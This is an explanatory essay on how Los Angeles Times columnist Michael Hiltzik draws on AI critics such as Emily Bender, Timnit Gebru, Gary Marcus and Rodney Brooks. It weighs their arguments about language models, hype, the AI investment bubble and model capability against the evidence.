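# Michael Hiltzik's use of AI critics such as Emily Bender and Gary Marcus

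## Who is Michael Hiltzik, and what do Bender, Gebru and Marcus argue?

Michael Hiltzik is a business columnist at the Los Angeles Times. According to the paper, he has written for it for more than 40 years, and his column runs in print on Sundays and Wednesdays. In 1999 he and his colleague Chuck Philips won a Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes cited their stories on corruption in the entertainment industry, including a sham charity sponsored by the academy behind the Grammy Awards and the return of payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play records.

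Hiltzik has long written about technology. The career summary in the Hillman Foundation's *Columns by Michael Hiltzik* lists technology writer and editor among his earlier jobs, along with investigative reporter and correspondent in Africa and Russia. In 1999 he published *Dealers of Lightning*, a history of Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory that developed much of the modern personal computer. The foundation gave him its 2024 prize for opinion journalism largely for columns that debunked false claims about vaccines, Social Security and the climate. Since at least 2022 he has also written sceptically about artificial intelligence, and has quoted the linguist Emily Bender in that work. Readers often group Bender with two other well-known critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. All three argue that companies oversell the technology, but they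 disagree about much else.

### How a language model produces text

Much of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on a very large body of text to predict the next "token", which may be a word, part of a word or a single character.

Suppose the words "She poured the coffee into the" occur ten times in the training text, followed by "cup" six times, "mug" three times and "sink" once. The simplest kind of model gives those next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process on the longer sentence, a hundred times or more for a paragraph. If it picks "cup" and the probability that "and" comes next is 0.2, the chance of getting "cup and" is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12.

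Counting soon fails, because most long sentences have never occurred before. Older programs avoided this problem by using only about the previous five words. A modern model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them gradually so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The trained model can then give reasonable probabilities for sentences nobody has written. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Companies now train models further, for instance on people's ratings of answers, but the models still produce text one token at a time.

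### The stochastic parrots paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether these models had grown too big. Their best-known claim is that the models produce text without having anything to report or a reader in mind. A person who wrote the coffee sentence would have both, along with some idea of what the reader already knew. The procedure above would print "sink" one time in ten whether or not anyone had poured coffee away.

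The theoretical argument for this claim is that a language pairs forms (sounds or marks on a page) with meanings. Training text supplies only the forms, so a model trained on it has no access to the meanings. As evidence, the authors cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from standard tests of language understanding. The authors argue that these experiments showed that models such as BERT, a Google model of that period, had been relying on the clues.

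"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's output seems to make sense because readers supply the meaning themselves. People interpret any text by imagining who produced it and what that person meant, even when there was no such person. The paper therefore calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a system that strings together linguistic forms according to probability, "without any reference to meaning".

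Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had made the theoretical argument a year earlier with a thought experiment, which *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, retells (Weil, 2023). Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. The deception works until the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to offer.

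Whether this settles the matter depends on what meaning is. Weil also interviewed Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, who holds that the meaning of a word is a description of the contexts in which it appears. If he is right, the training text contains meaning. Bender thinks words need to refer to things in the world to have meaning. The theoretical argument will therefore persuade mainly people who already share her view of language. The experimental evidence doesn't depend on that view, but it comes from models that are now many generations old.

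Most of the paper is about other things, and its warnings would stand even if Manning were right about meaning. The first warning is about bias, because text from the internet over-represents some people. Developers gathered GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, and in 2016 two thirds of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can make this worse. One large dataset left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, which would also have removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors cite a finding that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. They add that a model trained once on old text will keep repeating old attitudes after society has changed.

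Bender and colleagues also worry that nobody knows what is in the data. They say a dataset carries "documentation debt" when its makers never described it and it has become too large to describe afterwards. Nobody can trace a fault in such data or hold anyone responsible for it. Bender and colleagues recommend budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers.

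On the environment, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors rely on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which estimated that training one model with neural architecture search emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. The technique automatically tries out many designs, so its emissions are far higher than those of an ordinary training run. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives both of Strubell's estimates in pounds: 626,155 for the search and 1,438 for training BERT once, a ratio of more than 400 to one. Bender and Gebru's point about fairness doesn't depend on the larger number. They ask why people in the Maldives, whose islands may be under water by 2100, should pay for English-language models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

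They expect concrete harms, one of which had already happened. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The translation was fluent, so it showed no sign of a mistake. The paper's concluding list of harms includes stereotyping, extremist recruitment and wrongful arrest, but not human extinction.

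### Gebru's departure from Google

The paper is famous partly because of how Google reacted to it. Gebru co-led the company's ethical AI team, and language models were central to its business. In November 2020, a week before Thanksgiving, managers told her to retract the paper by the 27th.

Gebru gave her side of the story in an email to colleagues, which appears in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, and in an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020). She wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the public-relations and policy staff about the project before the writing began. Managers refused to tell her who had criticised the paper. She answered the criticisms in a six-page document, and a vice-president replied by asking her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken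 the authors' names off it.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email that Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone managers had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru replied on Twitter that she hadn't resigned. Information Age quotes her as saying she had asked for "simple conditions" and would respond after her vacation.

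These accounts overlap more than the disagreement over the word "fired" suggests. In both, Gebru set conditions and Google rejected them. Dean wrote in his email that she offered to "work on an end date", so even in his version the date was still open. Google then set it by cutting off her account while she was away. Dean's complaint about missing research looks weak. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it mentioned work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though the authors judged that work insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The dispute over notice is harder to judge, because Gebru may well have told the policy staff months ahead and still submitted the finished text late.

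More than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against the dismissal by mid-December. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-leader, put her name on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and lost her job in February 2021. Both women said Google had retaliated against them.

### Where the three critics part

Bender, who teaches at the University of Washington, objects to the term "artificial intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, Bender (2026) traces it to a 1950s grant proposal whose authors needed one label for a set of unrelated problems. She says it was a marketing term from the start. She argues that it now covers chess programs, protein prediction, face matching and chatbots, and so creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything. She would rather people named the particular technology. The history is useful, but her claim that these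 are all separate, purpose-built systems poorly describes a chatbot that translates, summarises and answers questions with one model. She and her co-authors had themselves noted in the 2021 paper that developers could adapt a single model to several such tasks with very few examples. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, her co-author on the 2025 book *The AI Con*, also reject warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

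Gebru studies bias in AI and who holds power over the technology. A well-known 2018 study she co-wrote found that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but worked almost perfectly on white men. She also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers, and later set up a research institute, DAIR, to work outside the influence of large companies.

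More recently she has attacked the motives behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks. With the philosopher Émile Torres she coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to use technology to remake or surpass humanity, or try to calculate how to do the most good over the very long run. In a conversation that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru calls the link from the pursuit of AGI to eugenics "direct". Her main example is Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of AGI who, she says, wanted to create "post-humans".

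Gebru is just as dismissive of arguments from existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some permanent and drastic loss for humanity. She recalls someone telling her that even a minute chance of a superintelligence destroying humanity should outweigh everything else, because so many people might live in the future. She found this ridiculous. Her account of where these ideas came from is relevant to her practical complaint, which is about who gets funding and whose worries get attention, but much less relevant to whether the danger is real. A forecast can be true even if its origins are bad, and people can believe AI is dangerous without multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous populations. Goertzel is also an awkward example, since Gebru says he had little influence in her part of the field.

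Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has studied how both minds and machines learn, has a different main complaint, which is that language models are bad engineering. In an interview with Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, he describes an experiment he published in 1998. He trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers in binary notation. They handled some even numbers they hadn't seen before, but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the networks had never had to return a final 1. A person would have learned the rule "copy the input" and applied it to anything. Marcus thinks today's models have the same weakness on a larger scale, doing well near their training data and failing far from it. He said this around early 2025, and added that the models couldn't do formal reasoning of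 the kind chess requires, a claim that has not held up as a general verdict on AI's reasoning.

Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with classical AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules. The label "AI-ethics critic" therefore fits him less well than it fits Bender or Gebru. He raises ethical complaints about issues such as stereotypes and copyright, but he traces many of them to the technical fault and wants someone to build better AI. Bender doubts that the project is coherent. Her encyclopedia article cites Marcus's statement that the brain is "a biological computer" as an example of the thinking she opposes.

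Marcus also disagreed with many ethics researchers in March 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter, which Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It cited the stochastic parrots paper, but PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that researchers whose work it cited criticised it harshly. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus called the letter imperfect and explained why he had signed anyway. He still thought language models were unreliable and nowhere near AGI, but companies were releasing them everywhere with almost no regulation, and he feared the models could "rip apart our social fabric". He wrote that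 many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones.

Marcus held much the same position in 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that scenario and wrote that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. In the same post he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that some of what Coxon said was true. Less than a month later he warned that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. These positions are consistent, because software doesn't need to be superintelligent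 to kill people if it is unreliable and in charge of something important.

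## Which experts do his AI columns quote?

Hiltzik quoted Bender in October 2022 and August 2025. He has given far more space to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When he argued in 2024 that an AI bubble was deflating, he took most of his evidence from investors, consultants and an economist.

### The October 2022 column

In *The artificial intelligence field is infected with hype*, Hiltzik quotes experts on Optimus, the humanoid robot that Elon Musk presented at Tesla's annual "AI Day" on September 30, 2022. The robot walked gingerly, waved its arms and held a watering can over some plant boxes. Musk told several hundred engineers, many of whom hoped to work for him, that it meant "a future where there is no poverty", but he had never explained what it was for. Experts watching from elsewhere were less excited. Christian Hubicki of Florida State University found it "not mind-blowing", and Ben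 Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Hiltzik that the event was "quite the dud".

Hiltzik used the robot mainly to introduce a complaint about journalism. He drew heavily on a checklist of 18 pitfalls in reporting on AI, which the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan posted on the day of the demonstration. They warn reporters against repeating company statements uncritically and against using pictures of humanoid robots. They also object to words such as "learning" and "seeing", which attribute human abilities to a program, and "magic" and "superhuman", which hide how mundane its task is. Kapoor remarks that people say AI is grading your homework, but nobody says that a telescope is looking at a star. An article that quotes only company spokespeople, or the researchers who built a tool, will probably be too optimistic about it. Hiltzik admitted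 that his own column fell into one of the pitfalls because it used a picture of a humanoid robot.

He gives two older examples of bad reporting. Newspapers once announced that software could grade student essays about as well as people could. Les Perelman of MIT then built a program that wrote gibberish, and showed that machine grading couldn't distinguish it from good writing. In 2019 CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists, but Kapoor says it didn't make clear that this was true of only a very narrow range of diseases. Perelman's example is stronger because he tested the software and it failed. Kapoor's criticism of CNN is fair, but a system that matches specialists on a few diseases is still useful for those diseases.

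Hiltzik quotes Bender near the end, where he asks how readers can avoid being duped. She warns them about a "sleight of hand" in which a writer shows them something in the form of a human product and invites them to treat it as the real thing. Hiltzik applies this to nonfiction, software and legal documents. A program can copy the form of a contract, he writes, without access to what makes a contract valid. This simplifies Bender's argument about form and meaning into a rule for newspaper readers. The rule has worked well for legal documents, as court cases involving many lawyers have since shown, but badly for software. By January 2026 Hiltzik himself was passing on Brooks's advice to build chatbots specialised for coding.

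The column ends with another line of Bender's, "Resist the urge to be impressed", which she had written earlier for readers of an article about some supposed advance. That is sensible advice for reading a press release, but someone who adopts it as a general attitude will be slow to notice when a system has improved. Hiltzik himself was more open-minded, writing that no one knows where AI is heading and that the transformation of civilization that Musk described was theoretically possible.

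Hiltzik also quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had written on Facebook that machines still had no way of learning how the world works, as babies do, and that a solution was not "just around the corner". LeCun's doubts about one claim don't make him a critic of the industry in Bender's sense, since he ran AI research at one of its largest companies.

In 2022 Hiltzik treated the worry about job losses as part of the AI hype. He answered a 2013 Oxford paper's estimate that computerization put 47% of American employment at risk with a passage from Shneiderman's book *Human Centered AI*. Shneiderman argues there that automation destroys some jobs but usually lowers costs and expands production, which leads to more employment. Hiltzik later came to share the worry, and in October 2026 he listed job losses among the present-day harms of the AI industry. Both positions can be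 true, since an economy can gain jobs overall while particular people lose theirs.

### Three columns on Rodney Brooks

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and once directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratories. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until he turned 95. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain date, some no earlier than a certain date, and others "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. Hiltzik devoted columns to the scorecards of January 2023, 2024 and 2026.

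In his January 2024 column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik explains why he trusts Brooks. He describes Brooks as "the opposite of a Luddite", someone who builds the technology but is independent enough to call out hype. Brooks also took almost 40 rides in Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco during 2023. One of the cars froze in the middle of an intersection in the path of an oncoming vehicle, whose driver slowed down in time.

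Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He counted large language models as that next big thing. He encouraged people "to do good things with LLMs" but told them not to believe that AGI was close, and he warned that another "AI winter", a period when interest and money dry up, might come soon. It had evidently not arrived by October 2026, when Hiltzik was reporting on Anthropic's plans to go public.

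Brooks's record of dated predictions is a better credential than most commentators on AI can offer, but Hiltzik makes too much of it. "They've held up very well," he wrote in 2024, repeating grades that Brooks had given himself. Many of the predictions also can't be meaningfully tested yet. For example, Brooks expects no robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. The lack of such a robot in 2024 supports him only slightly, because almost any prediction of a later date would also have held up.

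Hiltzik returned to Brooks in January 2026 in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*. Brooks said his forecasts had been "a little too optimistic" overall, and he had moved his forecast for a permanent Mars colony from no earlier than 2036 to no earlier than 2050. He criticized humanoid robots for lacking human dexterity, falling over and being unsafe to stand near when they walk. His experience is relevant because he was building such robots with his students in 1998. He also co-founded a company that makes robots for factories and warehouses, which working humanoids would presumably compete with. Hiltzik mentions the company but not the possible conflict of interest.

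Brooks describes language models much as Bender does. He says they have learned word probabilities, not facts, so they produce "something that sounds like an answer". He doesn't think more training will necessarily fix this. He wants developers to put guardrails around the models and build them for particular fields, and he expects a lot of that work over the next ten years. He approaches the technology as an engineer who wants to make it useful, which is much closer to Marcus's attitude than to Bender's.

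### The market argument of September 2024

Hiltzik's column *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* opened with Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. Its shares had fallen more than 22% from their peak of $136.33 on June 18, 2024. They fell 9.5% on one Tuesday in September, erasing $279 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any American stock up to then. Hiltzik took the decline as a sign that companies had bought AI for fear of missing out and then discovered that "usefulness is elusive".

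Share prices are weak evidence for that. Hiltzik gives other reasons for the fall, including forecasts of slower growth at Nvidia, a report of an antitrust subpoena (which the company denied receiving) and signs of a weaker American job market. A company can also be overpriced while its customers are happy. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), an academic study of how ChatGPT came to be hyped, quotes the column's headline as an example of the view that the bubble was about to burst. A year after the column, the bubble still hadn't burst, and *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* (Hiltzik, 2025) again told readers to get ready.

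Hiltzik's evidence about whether AI is useful is better, though uneven. One chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that an AI system for checking what executives had promised investors was "60% right, 40% wrong". Hiltzik also cites a comparison from Michael Cembalest, a market strategist at JPMorgan. In a British study of 1,020 mammograms, human experts found 18 cancers that an AI system missed, and the system found two that the experts missed. This shows that the system was a poor replacement for the experts, but not whether it would have helped them. Hiltzik acknowledges other studies in which AI was useful under a doctor's supervision.

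He also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which people who used GPT for business problem solving performed 23% worse than a control group. The consultants said it "isn't obvious" when the tool is a good fit, and that even people they had warned about wrong answers didn't challenge those answers. Their comments support Hiltzik's point about careless use, but also imply that the tool is a good fit for some tasks, which he says little about. His remark that, according to some experts, the bots were "getting dumber with every iteration" was wrong as a general description. He based it on OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 did worse than earlier models on some tasks.

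The economic case rests on spending and returns. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expected technology companies and others to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in the coming years, "with so far little to show for it". Gartner, a consultancy, placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in corporate finance. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, forecast that AI would raise American productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years, and GDP by about 1%.

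Acemoglu also argues that such figures don't show whether growth is good for people. He told Goldman Sachs that if companies invested a trillion dollars in deepfakes, that would add a trillion dollars to GDP, but most people wouldn't be happy about it. So even if growth far exceeded his forecast, it might not be worth having. Neither part of his argument depends on whether language models understand anything, so he could be wrong about productivity even if Bender is right about meaning, and vice versa.

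### Who appears, and how often

When Hiltzik writes about the courts, he quotes lawyers. His May 2025 column covered "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots invent. The legal blog Lowering the Bar cites the column in *Please Do Your Best Not to Appear in the “AI Hallucination Database”* (2025) and agrees with him that hallucinations are a growing problem for the profession. Hiltzik returned to the subject in early 2026 in *How a custody fight over an old dog*. By then a database kept by the French researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,174 cases, about 750 of them from American courts. Eugene Volokh of UCLA told Hiltzik there were probably many more that nobody had noticed.

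The headline refers to a custody dispute over a Labrador called Kyra. A lawyer in the case cited two precedents that didn't hold up, and the opposing side copied them into an order that a judge signed. One of them, "Marriage of Twigg", came from a blogger's article on Reddit. The lawyer later added three more false citations for that precedent, and conceded only that they "may have" come from AI tools. The case is therefore a less clear example of AI's failings than the headline suggests. The same column includes a clearer example from Oregon, where a federal magistrate threw out a $29 million lawsuit because of 15 fabricated citations and eight misquotations.

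In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Hiltzik (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the Rand Corporation, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute.

| Date | Subject | Experts quoted, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tesla's robot and AI hype | Shneiderman: the demonstration, jobs, human control. Hubicki: the demonstration. Kapoor and Narayanan: faults in reporting. Perelman: essay grading. LeCun: what machines can't yet learn. Bender: advice to readers |
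| January 2023 | Brooks's fifth scorecard | Brooks: why people expect too much of technology |
| January 2024 | Brooks's sixth scorecard | Brooks: robotaxis, language models, a possible AI winter |
| September 2024 | Nvidia's shares and AI's value to business | Acemoglu: productivity and social costs. Cembalest: mammograms and investment. Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group and Gartner: returns and business use |
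| August 2025 | GPT-5 and the AI bubble | Bender: chatbots and language |
| January 2026 | Brooks's eighth scorecard | Brooks: robotaxis, humanoid robots, language models |
| Early 2026 | Invented legal citations | Volokh: cases that go unnoticed |
| October 2026 | Fears of extinction | Vermeer: forecasts of extinction. Mitchell: misleading metaphors |

Brooks is the subject of three of these eight columns. Bender appears in two, and Acemoglu in one. Brooks matters more to the columns than these counts show, because the January columns would have no subject without him. Bender contributes only the last line and one piece of advice to the October 2022 column, and Kapoor, Narayanan and Shneiderman would still support its argument without her.

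Neither Gebru nor Marcus appears in the columns of October 2022, January 2024, September 2024, August 2025 or January 2026, or in the one about Kyra. None of the six contains the phrase "stochastic parrots". Hiltzik may have quoted Gebru or Marcus in his other columns on AI. In one from July 2023, he asked whether AI would make jobs obsolete and wipe out humanity, and the Los Angeles Times answered "Not on your life" in its summary. Currier, who blogs about copyright, lists another from October 2023, about a chatbot that Meta had trained on a database of 200,000 books, including Hiltzik's, without paying him.

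Hiltzik clearly agrees with Bender that chatbots only predict words, but the idea was common and he could have picked it up from any of several people. In September 2024 he made the point in his own voice, with the common jibe "autocomplete on steroids", and didn't mention her. In January 2026 he credited it to Brooks.

Most of the criticism he quotes had already been published. Bender's closing line in 2022 came from her earlier writing, LeCun's remark from Facebook, Acemoglu's from a paper and the Goldman Sachs report, and Brooks's in 2024 and 2026 mainly from his scorecards. Shneiderman commented to Hiltzik directly ("told me"). Kapoor may have too, though that is a guess based on the phrase "Kapoor says". Readers can look up published remarks for themselves, but quoting them gives Hiltzik no chance to question the critics about weak points.

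Hiltzik gave defenders of the technology less space. In 2022 he quoted Musk speaking on stage, and in October 2026 he reported denials from OpenAI and Anthropic in two disputes over credit for discoveries. He interviewed state senator Scott Wiener in September 2024, but Wiener was defending a bill to regulate AI.

The best exchange is with Waymo, in January 2026. On December 20, a power cut in San Francisco had put out the traffic lights and stranded many of the company's robotaxis, which were waiting for people to confirm what they should do. Brooks argued that cars needing so much human help aren't self-driving in the original sense of the term, which excluded remote drivers. When Hiltzik took this to Waymo, a spokesman, Mark Lewis, told him that staff only choose among paths when a car requests help, and that no human can drive it remotely. Hiltzik printed this serious answer to Brooks,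 but he printed nothing comparable about language models in that column or in September 2024, although independent researchers who find the models useful would not have been hard to reach.

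## How does he use the claim that chatbots do not understand language?

Hiltzik relies most heavily on this claim in his August 2025 column, where he uses it to help explain why investors should expect to lose money. OpenAI had released GPT-5, its newest model, on August 7. Hiltzik called it "a bust" and wrote that the public's belief that AI was advancing towards superhuman intelligence had come to a "screeching halt" that day. He based the column on an interview with Alex Hanna and on *The AI Con*, the book she wrote with Bender.

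Hiltzik argues that chatbots seem intelligent because they use language coherently, but that this isn't the same as thinking. He says that people who read fluent text imagine a mind behind it, and that AI companies exploit this. He adds that the companies have promised that scaling, or giving models more computing power and data, will lead to AGI. In his view, GPT-5 showed that scaling has stalled, so the investors who paid for it face a crash.

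Much of Hiltzik's evidence about GPT-5 consists of embarrassing mistakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. One user asked for a map of the United States and got states called "Tonnessee" and "West Wigina". It is fair to mock Altman for this, but spelling inside a picture is a poor test of a model that mostly writes text. In *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport also took GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled. The technology analyst Benedict Evans saw the same steady improvement as in every year since 2022, and "a pretty useful step towards a product". Both reactions make sense, because steady improvement would disappoint anyone who believed Altman.

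Hanna once worked on Google's ethical AI team and now directs research at DAIR, Gebru's institute. Gebru also praised the book on its cover. Hiltzik doesn't name Gebru in the column, but he took much of it from one of her closest colleagues. Hanna knows a lot about how technology companies market their products, but she is less obviously an authority on whether their shares are overpriced.

### Why people imagine a mind

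In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna object, as Bender does elsewhere, that the label "AI" makes many unrelated technologies look like one clever thing. They think chatbots contribute most to that illusion, because people can hardly read fluent language without imagining somebody who meant it.

Hiltzik's example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Bender explains in her encyclopedia article how little the program did. Some of its rules swapped pronouns and added a stock phrase, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Others looked for keywords, so a user who typed "everybody" might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" In its best-known version, the program imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions, a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world.

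Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw ELIZA's rules would realise that it understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and psychologists talked excitedly about using it to make therapy more widely available. These experiences helped turn him into a lifelong critic of AI. Hiltzik told readers about ELIZA again in October 2026.

ELIZA is very good evidence that people's impressions of a chatbot are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about what later chatbots lack, since people would presumably also imagine a mind behind a program that did understand them. To learn anything about the program itself, someone has to give it tasks and check the results, and ELIZA could not do such tasks.

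The charge that companies exploit the illusion is plausible but hard to measure. Bender calls the illusion a "parlour trick" and says it has been effective at attracting money. She cites global investment in AI of $252.3 billion in 2024, and a report that AI companies received 64% of the money invested in American startups in the first half of 2025. These figures show how much investors spent, but not how many mistook a chatbot for a mind. Some may have invested because they thought the programs were useful.

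### What Bender means by a stochastic parrot

Hiltzik relies on the idea of the stochastic parrot without using the phrase. He also writes that GPT-5 "extruded" its map; Bender calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

People still argue about what "stochastic parrots" means. In 2026 Bender published the post "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", and her co-author Margaret Mitchell also wrote an update. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) links to both and calls the analogy "increasingly contested". Bender had explained herself at length in an October 2024 interview, published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025).

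She said there that the phrase was meant to show vividly that language models deal only in the form of language. She thinks the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better guide than the bird, which undoubtedly has some kind of inner life. "Stochastic" reflects that the output is usually not a word-for-word copy. The phrase does imply that a language model has no thoughts of its own. She considers this a plain description of a model but a dehumanising insult when people use it about one another.

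Bender also admitted that she and her co-authors had felt they were on "thin ice" in late 2020. Most developers then used language models as parts of larger systems, for instance to choose the most likely of several transcriptions of a recording. A person had spoken the words, so the system's output conveyed what that person meant. She believes the rise of chatbots, which have no speaker behind them, has made the warning more important.

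None of this implies that the models are useless, but Bender goes that far when she says that a model only ever works out a likely next word, and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". She said much the same at Harvey Mudd College, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, and compared chatbots to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. This view is also one of her reasons for disliking the word "hallucination", which suggests that the model perceives things and is mostly right. Hiltzik repeats the objection about perception from the book.

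"By chance" is misleading here. The model doesn't check facts when it randomly chooses a word, but its probabilities come from what people wrote, and they nearly always wrote "Paris" after "The capital of France is". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, it will be right 99 times in 100 because of that pattern. A Magic 8 Ball, by contrast, gives the same range of answers whatever the question is. Companies now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward correct answers.

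Bender gives a better reply to claims about ability in her encyclopedia article. She points out that these claims extrapolate from scores on a finite set of test questions, and argues that they are unsupported without a theory of how the system gets the answers right. People may be looking at a program that models word patterns and calling it "reasoning". This worry is sensible for any test whose answers might have been in the training data, but it matters much less when somebody wants a piece of work done and can check it afterwards.

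Bender gives the example "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence". Changing "feared" to "advocated" changes who "they" refers to, and a translator into French has to know which group it is to choose the right pronoun. Bender says that patterns in text can approximate the answer but that the general case requires understanding. Language models now handle sentences like this routinely. Perhaps they have acquired some kind of understanding, or perhaps patterns go further than she expected, but either way the person who needed the translation gets it.

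### Understanding and usefulness

In the August 2025 column, Hiltzik conflates the claims that models lack understanding, that they lack useful ability, and that the industry is overvalued. But a tool can work well without understanding what it does. Bender and Hanna themselves note that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, and nobody thinks a calculator understands numbers. They also describe apps that schoolchildren use to make fake nude pictures of classmates, and these apps do harm because they work.

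Inferring share prices from what chatbots can do is no safer. Many investors in internet companies lost their money around 2000, even though the internet was extremely useful. Hiltzik compares AI companies with the dot-coms in this column but doesn't draw that lesson. Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, makes a related complaint about the technology critic Ed Zitron. She writes that he doubts so many things at once, from AI's usefulness to its revenue, that he has "too many impossibility assertions to actually sort them by plausibility". Hiltzik raises fewer doubts, but a reader of his column has the same trouble sorting them.

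A lack of understanding would still be relevant to what models can do if it predicted where they fail. In Bender's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned to imitate people's messages can't help when a bear attacks one of them. Marcus expects models to do badly on tasks far from their training data. Both predictions are about performance, which people have since tested a great deal.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks in METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the newest models were failing relatively few of these tasks by January 2026. One METR researcher made forecasts about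 software engineering on January 14 and found them "much too conservative" a month later, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The time horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, which is nearly five doublings. Progress had continued after August 7, 2025. Most of these tasks involve software, and a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for 27 hours.

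Hanna may still have been right about scaling in the narrow sense. More computing power and data might bring smaller gains than before while other methods bring larger ones. Hiltzik's mistake was to treat a disappointing product as evidence that the whole technology had stopped improving.

Mathematics is a harder case for him. He had complained that GPT-5 was no better at it than earlier models, or even worse. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, another OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that the number of pairs of points in a plane lying exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

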